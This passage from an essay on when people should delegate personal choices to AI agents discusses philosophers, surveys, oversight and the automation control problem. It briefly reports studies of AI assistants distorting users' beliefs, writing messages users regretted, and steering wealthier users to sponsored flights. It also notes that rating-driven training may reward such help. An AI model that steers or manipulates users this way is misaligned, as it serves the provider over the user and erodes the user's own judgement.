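For an everyday decision such as choosing a flight, Ruth can reasonably set *v* at what she would pay after trying both arrangements. For a decision that shapes her character or her relationships, she also needs reasons like those Mill and Scanlon give.

### Hard choices

Some decisions are also difficult to delegate because neither option is better, yet the two are not equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such choices hard and describes their options as "on a par".

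Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, gives the example of choosing between working as a musician, which offers more artistic pleasure, and working as an accountant, which offers more financial security. Suppose that after careful thought neither job seems better overall. If they were equally good, any small improvement to one would make it the better choice. But an extra $500 a year for the accountant doesn't make accountancy better. The two jobs are therefore not equally good, and since neither is better, they must stand in some fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

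Kozlovski uses this to decide what people should delegate. He rejects the common view that they should delegate small decisions and keep large ones, because algorithms already trade shares, assess loans and drive cars. He also rejects the idea that people should keep personal decisions. If one job really were the best for someone, it would be absurd to ignore that because the decision was personal. And some impersonal questions have no right answer, such as whether scarce treatment should go to the patients who are worst off or to those who would benefit most.

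Kozlovski concludes that the structure of the choice matters, not its stakes. If a choice has a best answer, an algorithm may be better than a person at finding it. A hard choice has no best answer, so the person has to commit to one option, and by committing she gives herself a new reason to pursue it. Someone who commits to a job in music over a more secure one becomes a person who puts art before security. An algorithm could easily pick one of the two jobs, but Kozlovski thinks anyone who let it would give up the power to shape who she is.

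His argument against stakes shows only that high stakes alone are not a reason to keep a decision. They might still matter when a choice is hard. Suppose Ruth can spend Friday at a concert or at dinner with an old friend. The concert is better for music, dinner is better for the friendship, and a $2 discount on the ticket would not decide the matter for her. That looks like a hard choice, yet she would lose very little by letting her phone decide. The structure of the choice determines whether there is a best answer for the phone to find, while the stakes affect how much of her life the decision shapes.

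#### Whether the options are really on a par

The $500 test would come out the same way if one job were better and the person couldn't tell which. Someone who is unsure whether music is much better or much worse for her will not change her mind for $500. Then an algorithm with more information about both careers and about her could help, and Kozlovski's reason for keeping the choice would no longer apply. The philosopher John Broome explains the result differently, arguing that "better" is vague, so that in the middle cases it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that music is the better choice. Kozlovski's conclusion would still mostly hold on this view, because more data would not reveal a definite answer.

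An agent could use a version of the test to decide when to consult Ruth. If she can't choose between two treatments, it could ask whether she could choose if one caused slightly less tiredness. If that wouldn't help her decide, the agent could look for facts that would, such as her own risk of a stroke. If those don't settle the matter, the agent should leave the choice to her.

Unlike in hard choices, a person's commitments already favour one side in the choices that concern Karlan. In one of his examples, someone believes in the academic life and objects to what corporate lawyers do, but money and prestige tempt him to apply to law school. Karlan would call that decision inauthentic because it goes against the person's sincere ideals. An algorithm that weighs salaries heavily could lead someone to the same mistake. Because that error would be about his values, a program with better information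 about them might avoid it, but such information would not help with a hard choice.

#### Committing to the machine's choice

Someone could reply to Kozlovski that if commitments create reasons, a person can commit to whatever a machine picks. Ruth might decide that she has agonised enough between two good jobs, let a program pick one, and then commit fully to it. She would still be the author of her life in one sense, since the program's answer would give her no reason to take the job until she committed to it. She may also have a good motive, such as wanting to be a person who doesn't spend years looking back at the other job.

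Kozlovski could answer that this commitment doesn't show a preference for music or accountancy, because she would have accepted either result. She has committed herself to a procedure without settling whether art matters more to her than security. If the program picks accountancy, she may still have to settle that question when the work first bores her.

The reply works best when Ruth can make the option her own afterwards, as many people have done when an employer sent them to a city they came to love. It works badly when the choice itself is supposed to mean something to another person. A man might well mind learning that Ruth had two equally appealing suitors and let a program pick him, however devoted she became. The reply is also weaker when she uses a program repeatedly. One job picked by a program can fit into a life that Ruth has otherwise shaped, but if a program settled every hard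 choice she faced, it would set the pattern of her life and she would only be accepting it.

### Danaher's assessment of AI assistants

In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), Danaher considers the objections that using AI assistants in private life causes mental decline, undermines autonomy and damages personal relationships. He finds some truth in each but thinks none is a reason to avoid the assistants altogether.

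Nicholas Carr, in *The Glass Cage* (2014), argues that people who hand over mental work get worse at it and may lose the ability to think deeply. Danaher accepts that skills fade with disuse but asks which ones. He was bad at budgeting and found it mind-numbing. When his bank began sorting his spending automatically, he stopped keeping track of it in his head, and he now saves more each month. Getting worse at budgeting did him almost no harm. To show that assistants are harmful in general, Carr would have to show that the decline spreads beyond the task or affects an ability people value for its own sake.

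Danaher says assistants could undermine autonomy in two ways. They can break the link between what a person decides and what happens, as when someone takes credit for vacuuming that a robot did. They can also shape which options people see. He thinks filtering often helps, because nobody can look through every film or book, and he doubts that companies influence people's options more than the Church once influenced the options of ordinary Europeans. He also thinks people can judge for themselves whether an assistant has made them happier, and can stop using it if it hasn't.

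That part of his assessment has held up least well. He was writing mainly about assistants that made recommendations and left the person to act, whereas an agent with standing authority breaks the link every time. He also thought personalised options would often serve the user's preferences rather than the company's, but personalisation can also serve the seller. In tests by Wu and colleagues, language models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off.

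The objection about relationships comes from Evan Selinger, who argues that apps that send affectionate messages to a user's partner are deceptive. Danaher replies that if he asks his phone to send three loving messages at random times during the week, and he means them, he deceives nobody. He gives more weight to Selinger's point that some messages are valuable because the sender is thinking of the other person at that moment. That value is lost when an assistant sends the message. But a text saying he has arrived safely matters only for its information, so he can leave it to the phone.

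People also do many things on autopilot without any software. Someone who automatically replies "I love you too" may be giving their partner no more thought than if an app had sent the reply. Danaher says that critics who accept the habit but reject the app have to explain the difference. They might say that people have more control over their habits, although customs and other people shape habits too. If they can't explain the difference, their objection is to thoughtlessness, and it counts against an assistant only to the extent that the assistant encourages thoughtlessness.

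He turns the assessment into three principles, each of which weighs a risk against a reward.

| Risk | Less reason to worry | More reason to worry |
|---|---|---|
| Mental decline | The task matters for its result, and the user is unlikely to lose access to the assistant | The task matters for its own sake, or the user may have to do it without help |
| Lost autonomy | There are too many options to sort through, and the maker's motives are acceptable | There are few options, and the user finds the maker's motives or power abhorrent |
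| Damaged relationships | The content or effect of the act matters, and nobody is misled | The value lies in the user's attention at that moment |

Delegating the route passes all three tests, provided Ruth can manage if her phone dies. Delegating the present fails on relationships if the agent does everything. The flight is a mixed case on autonomy, because the agent helps Ruth sort through hundreds of fares but its provider may earn a commission. Danaher says that such cases need judgement, but he doesn't say how to make the trade-off. Ruth can get further with the break-even rule, in which the provider's motives lower *a*, the help with sorting fares raises *c*, and whatever she loses by not choosing is included in *v*.

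### What Ruth gains by not choosing

The mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1911 that civilisation advances as people become able to do more things without thinking about them. He compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which an army can make only a few times and should save for decisive moments. If Ruth has one free evening before the wedding, an hour comparing fares leaves her an hour less for her speech.

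The value of that hour changes from week to week. The effort she saved was a small term in the break-even rule when it was worth $3. If she is so busy that delegating the flight is worth $15, and she still values choosing at $5, the break-even accuracy falls from 82% to 70%, so an agent that wasn't worth using in a quiet month may be worth using in a busy one.

Some people would gain more than others from handing decisions to an agent. Danaher cites research by Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir, who argue that people short of money, food or time think so much about the shortage that they have less attention for everything else. One study he mentions linked a low income to a deficit of up to 15 IQ points. Attempts to repeat experiments on scarcity have had mixed results, so that figure may be too high. But a parent with two jobs and overdue bills would probably still gain more from an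 agent that handles them than Ruth would from one that books her flight.

Not choosing can also be a relief in itself. The psychologist Barry Schwartz argues that too many options leave people unable to decide and more likely to regret what they pick, though Danaher notes that the evidence is mixed. The people who paid not to choose in the experiment by Freundt and colleagues faced only two lotteries, so having too many options can't be the whole reason people avoid choosing.

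Carr argues, against Whitehead, that people may not use the attention they save for anything important. Ruth may spend the hour she saves watching videos instead of working on her speech. She might still enjoy the videos more than comparing fares, which would also be a gain, though a smaller one than Whitehead had in mind.

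## The person's own preferences and consent

Ruth might want to hand over a choice even if she could make it well. Cass Sunstein argues in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014) that this preference deserves respect. People may have it because they are short of attention, or know that they lack information or are biased, and many would pay an institution they trust to make decisions about their pension or health. Suppose Ruth asks an agent to pick her flight, but its designers make her rank twelve flights first because they think choosing is good for her. Sunstein calls this choice-requiring paternalism. He has no such objection to asking people to choose if they can decline and take a default.

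For Sunstein, whether someone should choose depends largely on how burdensome the decision is and how much harm errors would do. The break-even rule already includes both. His argument adds that Ruth's own wish not to choose counts, so a designer who thinks she undervalues choosing can tell her so but needs a much better reason to force her to choose. This helps to show that she is entitled to delegate, but delegating could still be a mistake, because she can misjudge both the burden and the harm.

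Sunstein also values choosing as a way to learn and to develop one's own preferences. In his survey on "predictive shopping", in which a company uses records of past choices to predict what its customers will want, most respondents preferred to choose for themselves. Such predictions can also become outdated, because the records stop growing once the customer stops choosing. If Ruth handed over her choice of books at 30, the program would have good evidence of what she liked then, but little of what she came to like later.

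### Asking an agent to refuse

Ruth can want to buy a coat and also wish she didn't want to. In a 1971 paper on free will, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a desire about another desire a second-order desire. He used the term second-order volition for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. His best-known example is an unwilling addict who craves a drug but wants the craving not to move him to act. When the addict takes the drug, he can say that he is moved by "a force other than his own", in Frankfurt's words, quoted in Pomona College course notes. The addict does what he wants but lacks free will, which an MIT OpenCourseWare handout explains as roughly the freedom to will what one wants.

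On this view, an agent could sometimes give Ruth more control over her life by refusing one of her requests. Jon Elster described such arrangements in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Elster calls this self-binding, and it requires the person to change something in the outside world. Giving an agent a spending limit meets this condition, but privately resolving to spend less doesn't.

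#### A spending limit

Suppose that in January, Ruth tells her agent to keep her spending on clothes below $300 a month and not to raise the limit even if she asks later. Late one evening in February, with $250 already spent, she sees a coat for $200 and asks the agent to raise the limit.

The coat would give her $150 worth of pleasure straight away, and the $200 bill would come later. That evening, she gives anything in the future only 60% of its full weight, so the bill feels like $120. The coat seems to be worth $30 more than it costs, and she wants it. If the agent can't place the order until tomorrow, the pleasure is also in the future and feels like $90. The coat then seems to be worth $30 less than it costs, and she no longer wants it, just as she wouldn't have wanted it in January.

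Suppose an airline has lost her suitcase on the way to her brother's wedding, and a $200 outfit would be worth $500 to her. A day's delay wouldn't change her mind about wanting the outfit, but it might leave her without suitable clothes for the wedding.

#### Which Ruth has authority

Ruth was calm in January and foresaw a request like the one for the coat, which is a good reason to follow the instruction she gave then. But calm people can make bad rules. A pregnant woman might tell her midwife to withhold pain relief whatever she says later, and then beg for it during labour. Few people would want the midwife to refuse, partly because the woman may not have known how bad the pain would be. Ruth had bought plenty of coats before January and knew what it was like to want one, so her instruction deserves more weight than the pregnant woman's.

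Frankfurt's distinction suggests asking whether Ruth, in February, wants to be moved by her desire for the coat. If she half hopes that the agent will refuse, she still supports the limit. If she has decided that she was being needlessly mean to herself, the agent would be enforcing a value she has given up. Karlan, following the philosopher David Brink, similarly distinguishes authenticity from prudence. Authenticity means acting on the ideals a person sincerely accepts at the time, while prudence also takes account of the ideals she will hold later. Buying the coat would therefore be inauthentic only if Ruth still believes in thrift.

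A common objection to Frankfurt is that second-order desires are only more desires, so it is unclear why they should have authority. Ruth may have learned her dislike of spending from a father who resented every purchase. Asking whether she approves of that dislike adds a third level, which raises the same question. Scanlon points out that a desire a person didn't freely adopt may still be truly part of her because of its role in her life or its relation to her other desires. The limit would then have more authority if it fitted with other things she cares about, such as saving for a house, though an agent could not easily judge that at eleven at night.

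It doesn't have to if Ruth settles the rules in advance. The limit could lift 24 hours after she asks, or immediately in cases she has listed, such as lost luggage, and it could expire after six months unless she renews it. Her decision in February would then stand, provided she still wanted the coat the next day. This works well for clothes because waiting a day usually does little harm. She should also check whether the agent's provider earns anything from the shops, since that would give it a reason to make the exceptions generous.

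### What valid consent needs

Ruth's consent is valid only if she understands what she is agreeing to, has a real alternative, agrees to a defined scope and is free to withdraw.

She needs to know what the agent may do without asking, what happens if she says nothing, how often it goes wrong for people like her, and who pays its provider. She doesn't need to understand how the model works. A long page of terms may state all this without her taking it in. To check her understanding, she could predict what the agent would do in a few awkward cases, such as a cheap flight with a 40-minute connection, and then try them. If the results keep surprising her, she has agreed to something different from what she thought.

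The alternative to delegating must also be one Ruth could reasonably take. If the only nearby clinic requires patients to let its program set their doses, her signature shows little more than that she needs a doctor. The alternative can be somewhat worse than delegating. She could reasonably ring the clinic and wait ten minutes, but she probably couldn't be expected to travel for a day to another clinic.

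Scope matters because Ruth can't consent to something she has no way of foreseeing. "Look after my health" might cover changing the time of a tablet by an hour or sharing her records with an insurer. Her consent can also go out of date if the provider replaces the model behind the agent, because the program acting for her is no longer the one she agreed to. She may not care if the agent only books flights, but a dosing program should ask her again.

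Freedom to withdraw seems to conflict with self-binding. If Ruth can cancel her spending limit at any moment, it won't restrain her when she needs it to, but if she can never cancel it, she can't correct a mistake she made in setting it. A delay before cancellation and an expiry date mostly resolve this, because she can always get out, though she may have to wait. She needs stronger reasons to accept a longer delay or a wider scope. Waiting a day to buy clothes is a small commitment. Promising to follow a savings program for ten years whatever happens would put her closer to Oshana's monk, who has given up the power to manage his own life.

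Consent that meets these conditions largely establishes that Ruth may delegate, at least where her own interests are concerned, but it doesn't make the agent more accurate.

### When the system shapes the preferences

A preference is weaker support for delegation if the algorithm helped to produce it. Elster discussed a related problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, meaning one that a person forms because the other options are out of reach. Such a preference might reverse as soon as those options become available. Elster contrasted adaptive preferences with those formed through learning. Someone who has lived in both a city and a village may prefer the village because she knows what each is like, and she will probably still prefer it if she gets the chance to move back to the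 city.

An algorithm that narrows a person's options can change her preferences, and its provider can then cite the new preferences as proof that it serves her well. Suppose a dating program sorts people into homebodies and travellers. Ruth would at first choose the homebody 52% of the time if shown one of each, so the program shows her only homebodies. If her taste moves a fifth of the way each month towards what she sees, after a year she will choose the homebody 97% of the time. The provider could then claim that its program predicts her taste almost perfectly, but it could have made the same claim if she had started at 48%, been shown only travellers, and come to choose the traveller 97% of the time.

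The speed of that change is invented, but the example shows why Ruth's approval after a year is poor evidence. Better evidence would be what she wanted before she joined, whom she likes when she meets people without the program, or how she responds to a few profiles it picks at random each month. She could also apply Christman's test by asking whether she would feel alienated from her taste if she knew how she came by it. The test is less reliable if the program has also influenced her standards.

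Other people shape tastes too. A friend might drag Ruth to concerts until she likes jazz, and she may be grateful. The friend would be giving her something new to compare with what she already knew, whereas the dating program removed half the options she could have compared.

#### Evidence from conversations with Claude

No study in the literature on AI assistants follows people for long enough to measure this circular effect well. The nearest large one, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could disempower users by giving them false beliefs, replacing their value judgements or leading them to act against their own values. One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones,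 and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and both models were versions of the system under study.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with about 5% on healthcare and wellness and less than 1% on software.

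These figures measure potential harm. To detect actual harm, the researchers looked for signs such as regret or actions based on a false belief. They found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% (about 270 conversations). Some people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret.

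The researchers found no case in which a user's value judgements had actually changed for the worse. That is only slightly reassuring, because their method could detect such a change only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. It would miss someone whose values had shifted over a year, because that person would have no reason to complain.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Such conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not tell why. Training models to earn good ratings may therefore encourage help that takes over a person's judgement. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could also mean people like to defer. Users usually asked for the verdict or the script themselves, and the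 researchers don't count deference as harmful in itself. They count it as harmful if the user ends up with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't match her values.

That is a useful limit on Sunstein's argument. Ruth might ask an agent to write a difficult message because she is busy and knows what she wants to say, or because she no longer trusts herself to know. Her request and the rating she gives afterwards could be the same in both cases.

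### What people say they would delegate

Surveys can show what people would accept before an agent has had much chance to influence them. A survey by Wheeler and colleagues covered 45 tasks, five in each of nine areas of life. Each of the 289 respondents rated one randomly chosen task from each area, giving 2,601 ratings. The table gives the average amount of the task they wanted an AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it).

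| Area | Average |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning and skills | 2.26 |
| Household management | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

Trust in the agent predicted these answers best. With other factors held constant, each extra point of wanting the AI to take the lead was associated with 0.20 of a point more automation, and each extra point of expected savings with 0.07 more. Having used AI for the task before was associated with 0.16 more, perhaps because experience makes people comfortable or because willing people try it first. Each extra point of worry that life would become less fulfilling was associated with 0.08 less. Privacy concern was highest for finance and mental health, but it did not predict the answers once the model included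 the other factors.

Wheeler and colleagues emphasise "bounded autonomy", in which the person keeps the final say, although only 8.8% of the open answers explicitly asked for oversight or final control. The survey invited those answers only from people who wanted the AI to do at least some of the task, so it missed the people most likely to insist on control. The ratings support bounded autonomy better, since respondents on average trusted a team of a human and an AI more than an AI alone (3.43 versus 3.02 on a five-point scale).

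An older survey, *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019), found even less support for full delegation. It had two versions, each collecting about five answers for each of 100 tasks, and no task had an average preference for full automation. In the newer survey, 15.0% of individual ratings were for handing over the entire task, but the two surveys used different questions and samples, so they don't show how far opinion has moved. Lubars and Tan also found that people hardly agreed with one another about tasks they would do themselves. Two of the most divisive were cleaning the house and breaking up with a partner. When people disagree that much, their average preference gives Ruth little guidance about what she should want.

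#### Why stated willingness can mislead

Both surveys were about imagined tasks, and people's willingness can change once they see an algorithm at work. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do on their course, and to choose whether their pay would depend on a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had seen the model perform, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than a person.

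In the break-even rule's terms, those participants lowered their estimate of *a* too far relative to *h* after a mistake. Ruth might do the same after one bad booking. If the agent has made two mistakes on 20 flights and she used to make four in the same number, the agent has the better record, but she may remember only the night she spent in an airport. In a later study, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

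Other people trust algorithms readily. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), participants estimated things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then revised their estimates after receiving advice. They moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. This preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

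The results conflict less than the titles suggest, because people who are only taking advice often haven't seen the algorithm fail. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, reviewed 163 studies and proposed a broader explanation, which is that people tend to prefer an AI when they think that it is more capable than a human and that the task doesn't call for personal treatment. Otherwise, they tend to prefer the human.

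Ruth's willingness to delegate depends on her beliefs about the AI and the task, and those beliefs can be wrong. She may reject a good dosing program because she thinks her case is special, although the clinicians in Grove and Meehl's studies seldom gained from knowing more about each case. Or she may trust a bad program because it sounds capable. Her willingness is good evidence of how she would feel about delegating, but she still has to check whether the program decides well.

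### People who cannot now choose

An unconscious patient can't consent, but the law has exceptions that let others act for her. Usually a relative tries to decide as the patient would have. According to a review cited in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026), relatives and other stand-ins get the patient's wishes wrong in about a third of cases.

A patient preference predictor, as Annette Rid and David Wendler call it, is a program that predicts a patient's choice from data on similar patients, and it might do better than a relative. Suppose 80% of patients like Ruth accept an invasive treatment. The program would choose it for all of them and be right 80% of the time, while a relative is right two times out of three. But it would get the other 20% wrong for a reason unrelated to them as individuals. Karlan asks how such a patient has been wronged. One answer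 is that nobody asked for her reasons, though someone could have known them. A relative who remembers Ruth saying that she would hate to live on a ventilator has evidence about her in particular, even if relatives make more mistakes overall.

Sim and colleagues tried a more personal approach, asking 15 people in Singapore aged 40 or over to train an agent based on the language model GPT-4o to make decisions about resuscitation on their behalf. Each person listed what mattered to them, such as independence or time with family, and rated how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. They then went through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. In each, they decided whether they would want resuscitation, saw what the agent had decided, and gave it feedback that it could use in the next scenario.

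Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 decisions (86.7%). In nine of those, the agent had chosen the opposite of what they had just chosen, and they changed their minds after reading its reasons. The agent matched their original choice in only 56 cases (about 75%). A rule that ignored the participants and chose resuscitation only in the two of the five scenarios with the best outlook would have matched 53. That rule benefits from hindsight and the study was small, but the comparison gives little evidence that the agent had learned much about each person.

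Nine of the 15 participants revised at least one of their stated preferences. This may show useful reflection, since several participants said that the scenarios made them notice details they had not considered. But the agent may also have persuaded them with a fluent argument. If so, it partly produced the agreement that is supposed to show it can represent them, much as the dating program did with Ruth's taste. An unconscious patient couldn't object if the agent's argument was wrong.

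The break-even rule can still help, with *h* as the accuracy of whoever would otherwise decide. Ruth loses nothing by not making a choice she can't make, so *v* is close to zero, and an agent would need to be about as accurate as her brother. Six of the 15 participants could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them. In their case, *h* might be the accuracy of a doctor or public guardian who has never met them, and an agent with fairly modest accuracy could satisfy the rule.

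Accuracy alone isn't enough, because the two possible mistakes have very different consequences. The agent chose resuscitation in 13 of the 43 cases where participants didn't want it, and refused it in 6 of the 32 cases where they did. Resuscitating someone against her wishes can cause great suffering, but doctors may be able to stop further treatment later, whereas nobody can reverse a refusal that leads to death. An agent that might refuse treatment should therefore have to meet a higher threshold than one that can only ask doctors to continue it, unless the patient has clearly said she fears unwanted treatment more.

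Some patients can't make the decision but still have feelings about their lives. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with dementia who seemed very happy. He argued that if she had earlier refused life-prolonging treatment in the event of dementia, doctors should respect the refusal because it expressed her view of her life as a whole. Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law and medical ethics, objected that this could mean letting a contented patient die because of values she no longer has.

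The spending limit raised the same question, but here waiting a day won't help, since Margo will be no more able to reflect tomorrow. If Ruth wants an agent to act for her in that situation, she should decide now how much her later contentment ought to count. She should also name a person who can overrule the agent after meeting her as she is then.

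## Keeping the ability to check and take back a decision

Naming someone who can overrule an agent is one way to apply the more general "decide-to-delegate" model, which Prunkl discusses. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) drew this model from a comparison of six sets of ethical principles for AI. In the model, people keep the power to choose which decisions they delegate. They may delegate a decision for a strong enough reason, such as a better result, but the delegation should remain "overridable in principle", as when a pilot turns off the autopilot and flies the plane.

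The power to take back a decision may be useless in practice. Ruth's savings program may have a stop button, but it won't help much if she hears about a bad trade a month later or no longer remembers why she split her savings as she did. Floridi and colleagues raise part of this problem when they warn that people who delegate in the wrong way may become less able to monitor a system and correct its errors. The earlier option-value argument for trying out an uncertain program also assumed that Ruth would notice if the program was bad and then drop it.

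### The control problem

"Ironies of Automation" (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why a person supervising an automated system might not notice its mistakes. Engineers automate a task because a machine can do it better than a person, and then they ask a person to watch the machine. People who supervise a reliable but imperfect system tend to stop checking it. Later researchers call this tendency the control problem, and four human limits contribute to it.

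The most basic obstacle to checking is limited human capacity. A savings program can weigh thousands of holdings and trade in a fraction of a second, so Ruth can't check each trade as it happens. At best she can judge whether the results look acceptable. But if she delegated because her own judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear how she would judge them. Bainbridge wrote that a monitor in this position "has been given an impossible task".

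People also lose attention over time. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not stay focused for more than about half an hour on something where very little happened. A driver whose car steers itself has this problem on every long journey. If she suddenly has to take over, her workload goes from almost nothing to a great deal within seconds.

Bainbridge wrote little about supervisors' attitudes, which researchers have since studied closely. People who supervise a system that nearly always works come to assume that it always will. Some stop watching it, which researchers call complacency. Others keep watching but trust the system over other evidence, including their own senses, which is called automation bias. Complacency is worse when people have other work to do, because they attend to whatever seems to need it. When the system is less reliable, supervisors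 are less complacent and detect more of its failures.

Skill fades without practice. Someone who was good at a task but has spent five years watching a machine do it may be a beginner again when the machine fails. People remember how to do things largely by doing them and seeing what happens, so reading the manual isn't enough.

The obvious remedies for complacency have had limited success. Experts are about as prone to it as novices, and training and warnings do little to prevent it. Adding a second supervisor may not help either, because people tend to make less effort when they share a task. In one experiment, people who had to answer for their accuracy showed less automation bias, though reviewers of the research do not consider the result conclusive. Catch trials, in which the system occasionally makes a deliberate error to test whether the supervisor notices, look more promising. If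 they work, they do so by making a reliable system seem less reliable.

### What checking is worth

In the Robohub article that was the starting point for the break-even rule, Mateos-Garcia also considers when supervision is worth paying for. A supervisor who catches a mistake replaces a penalty with a reward, which is a gain of *r* + *p*. The algorithm makes mistakes at a rate of 1 − *a*. Supervision therefore pays when

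(*r* + *p*)(1 − *a*)*k* > the cost of supervision per decision

Mateos-Garcia uses *k* for the chance that a supervisor checks a decision, and assumes that supervisors catch every mistake in the decisions they check. The control problem makes that assumption unrealistic, so here *k* is the share of all mistakes that the supervisor catches and corrects.

For Ruth's flights, *r* + *p* is $100. If she catches half the agent's mistakes, checking is worth $5 per booking when the agent is right 90% of the time, but only 50 cents when it is right 99% of the time. If she values the effort of a check at $2, she should stop checking once the agent's accuracy passes 96%. So some apparent complacency is a sensible use of time. It becomes a problem if Ruth, her family or the agent's provider still counts on her to catch mistakes after she has stopped checking.

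According to Mateos-Garcia, one reason to keep a supervisor even when mistakes are cheap is that an algorithm's accuracy may suddenly drop. If the agent's accuracy fell from 99% to 80%, the value of a supervisor who caught half its mistakes would rise from 50 cents to $10 per booking. But after years of 99% accuracy, people learn to stop looking. If Ruth catches only one mistake in 20 by the time accuracy drops, her supervision is worth $1 per booking instead of $10.

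The formula leaves out the harm supervisors can do by overruling correct decisions. Suppose Ruth catches half the agent's mistakes but also wrongly changes 2% of its good bookings. If the agent is right 90% of the time, she still adds $3.20 per booking before counting her effort. If it is right 99% of the time, she loses $1.48 per booking, because there are few mistakes to catch and she still spoils 2% of the good bookings.

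### The "better than human" standard

Because of the control problem, a growing number of specialists in how people work with machines have concluded, somewhat reluctantly, that an algorithm usually should not make high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly better than a proficient human. They also accept splitting a task so that the machine handles only the parts it does extremely well, or using a tool so plainly imperfect that nobody is tempted to trust it.

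The worry is about systems that are good enough to make people stop checking but not good enough to work unchecked. A more accurate tool can even lead to worse decisions if people check it less. For example, using invented catch rates, if a tool is right 70% of the time and a wary supervisor catches 80% of its mistakes, 94% of the final decisions are right. If a tool is right 90% of the time and a relaxed supervisor catches 30% of its mistakes, 93% are right. But the wary supervisor has to work much harder, so the second tool might still be the better choice for something like flights.

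This reasoning shows that nobody should count on supervision to make up for a tool's faults without evidence that the supervision works, but it doesn't show that the tool has to be *significantly* better than a person. Even if Ruth catches none of the agent's mistakes, the break-even accuracy is still 82%, so she gains by using an agent that is right 85% of the time. In medicine, refusing a program that was slightly better than the doctors would mean accepting the doctors' extra mistakes.

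The possibility of an unnoticed decline is a better argument for a margin. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent's accuracy has dropped from 85% to 60% without anyone noticing. Its average accuracy is then 82.5%, barely above break-even. If the chance is 20%, the average is 80% and she should book for herself. A good supervisor would notice the drop, so the margin could be smaller. The margin by which an algorithm must outperform a person therefore depends on how likely the algorithm is to get worse and how long it would take someone to notice.

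#### Near-perfect systems

A system can be better than a person without being nearly perfect. Supporters of the standard tend to merge these two conditions when they also claim that complacency practically stops being dangerous once a system is reliable enough. Nobody worries, for example, that drivers fail to monitor an automatic gearbox. But in one comparison, a program that predicted US Supreme Court rulings with 75% accuracy, against 60% for a group of 83 legal experts, was still wrong a quarter of the time.

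A supervisor's complacency does little harm when the system is nearly perfect, because there are few mistakes to miss. If the system is merely better than its supervisor, complacency does more harm when the supervisor could have caught the system's mistakes. This is often the case, since someone who is worse on average may still spot kinds of errors the machine can't. Ruth might be worse than the agent at finding fares and still know at once that it has booked a trip to the wrong Birmingham.

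Even a nearly perfect algorithm isn't good enough if its rare mistakes do great harm, as with a savings program that could lose Ruth her home. The remaining failures may also be the hardest to deal with. Autopilots, for example, have become so good that they fail mainly in complicated situations their designers didn't foresee, so airlines can't train pilots for them.

### People and AI working together

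A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone, which suggests that human supervision often doesn't work well. The combination tended to do better when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse when the AI was better. This is to be expected when a person has the final say, because someone less accurate than the AI will change too many of its right answers.

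Later evidence is more mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of doctors who used AI, found that it helped them detect things in images and during examinations. In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial of nearly 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support, which suggests that it did not lead radiologists to overlook more cancers.

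In the one randomised trial that Sánchez identified, access to GPT-4 did not help doctors with open-ended diagnosis. Doctors who could consult it scored 76% on written cases and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. It is now an old model, but a stronger one would not close the gap between the model alone and doctors using it unless doctors also became better at knowing when to follow it. Following it more often isn't enough, because in other studies the accuracy of people reading medical images fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Even doctors trained in how AI works were misled by its mistakes.

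The division of work may explain part of the difference. Buijsman and colleagues argue that people do badly when they mainly correct an AI doing the same task. They cite a study in which consultants' problem-solving was 23% worse when they revised a report that a language model had drafted. By contrast, a breast-screening study had one radiologist and one AI system read each scan independently, and referred a woman for more tests if either suspected cancer. The radiologists never saw the AI's answer, so it could not make them complacent, and they kept using their skills. Screening became more sensitive and took less work.

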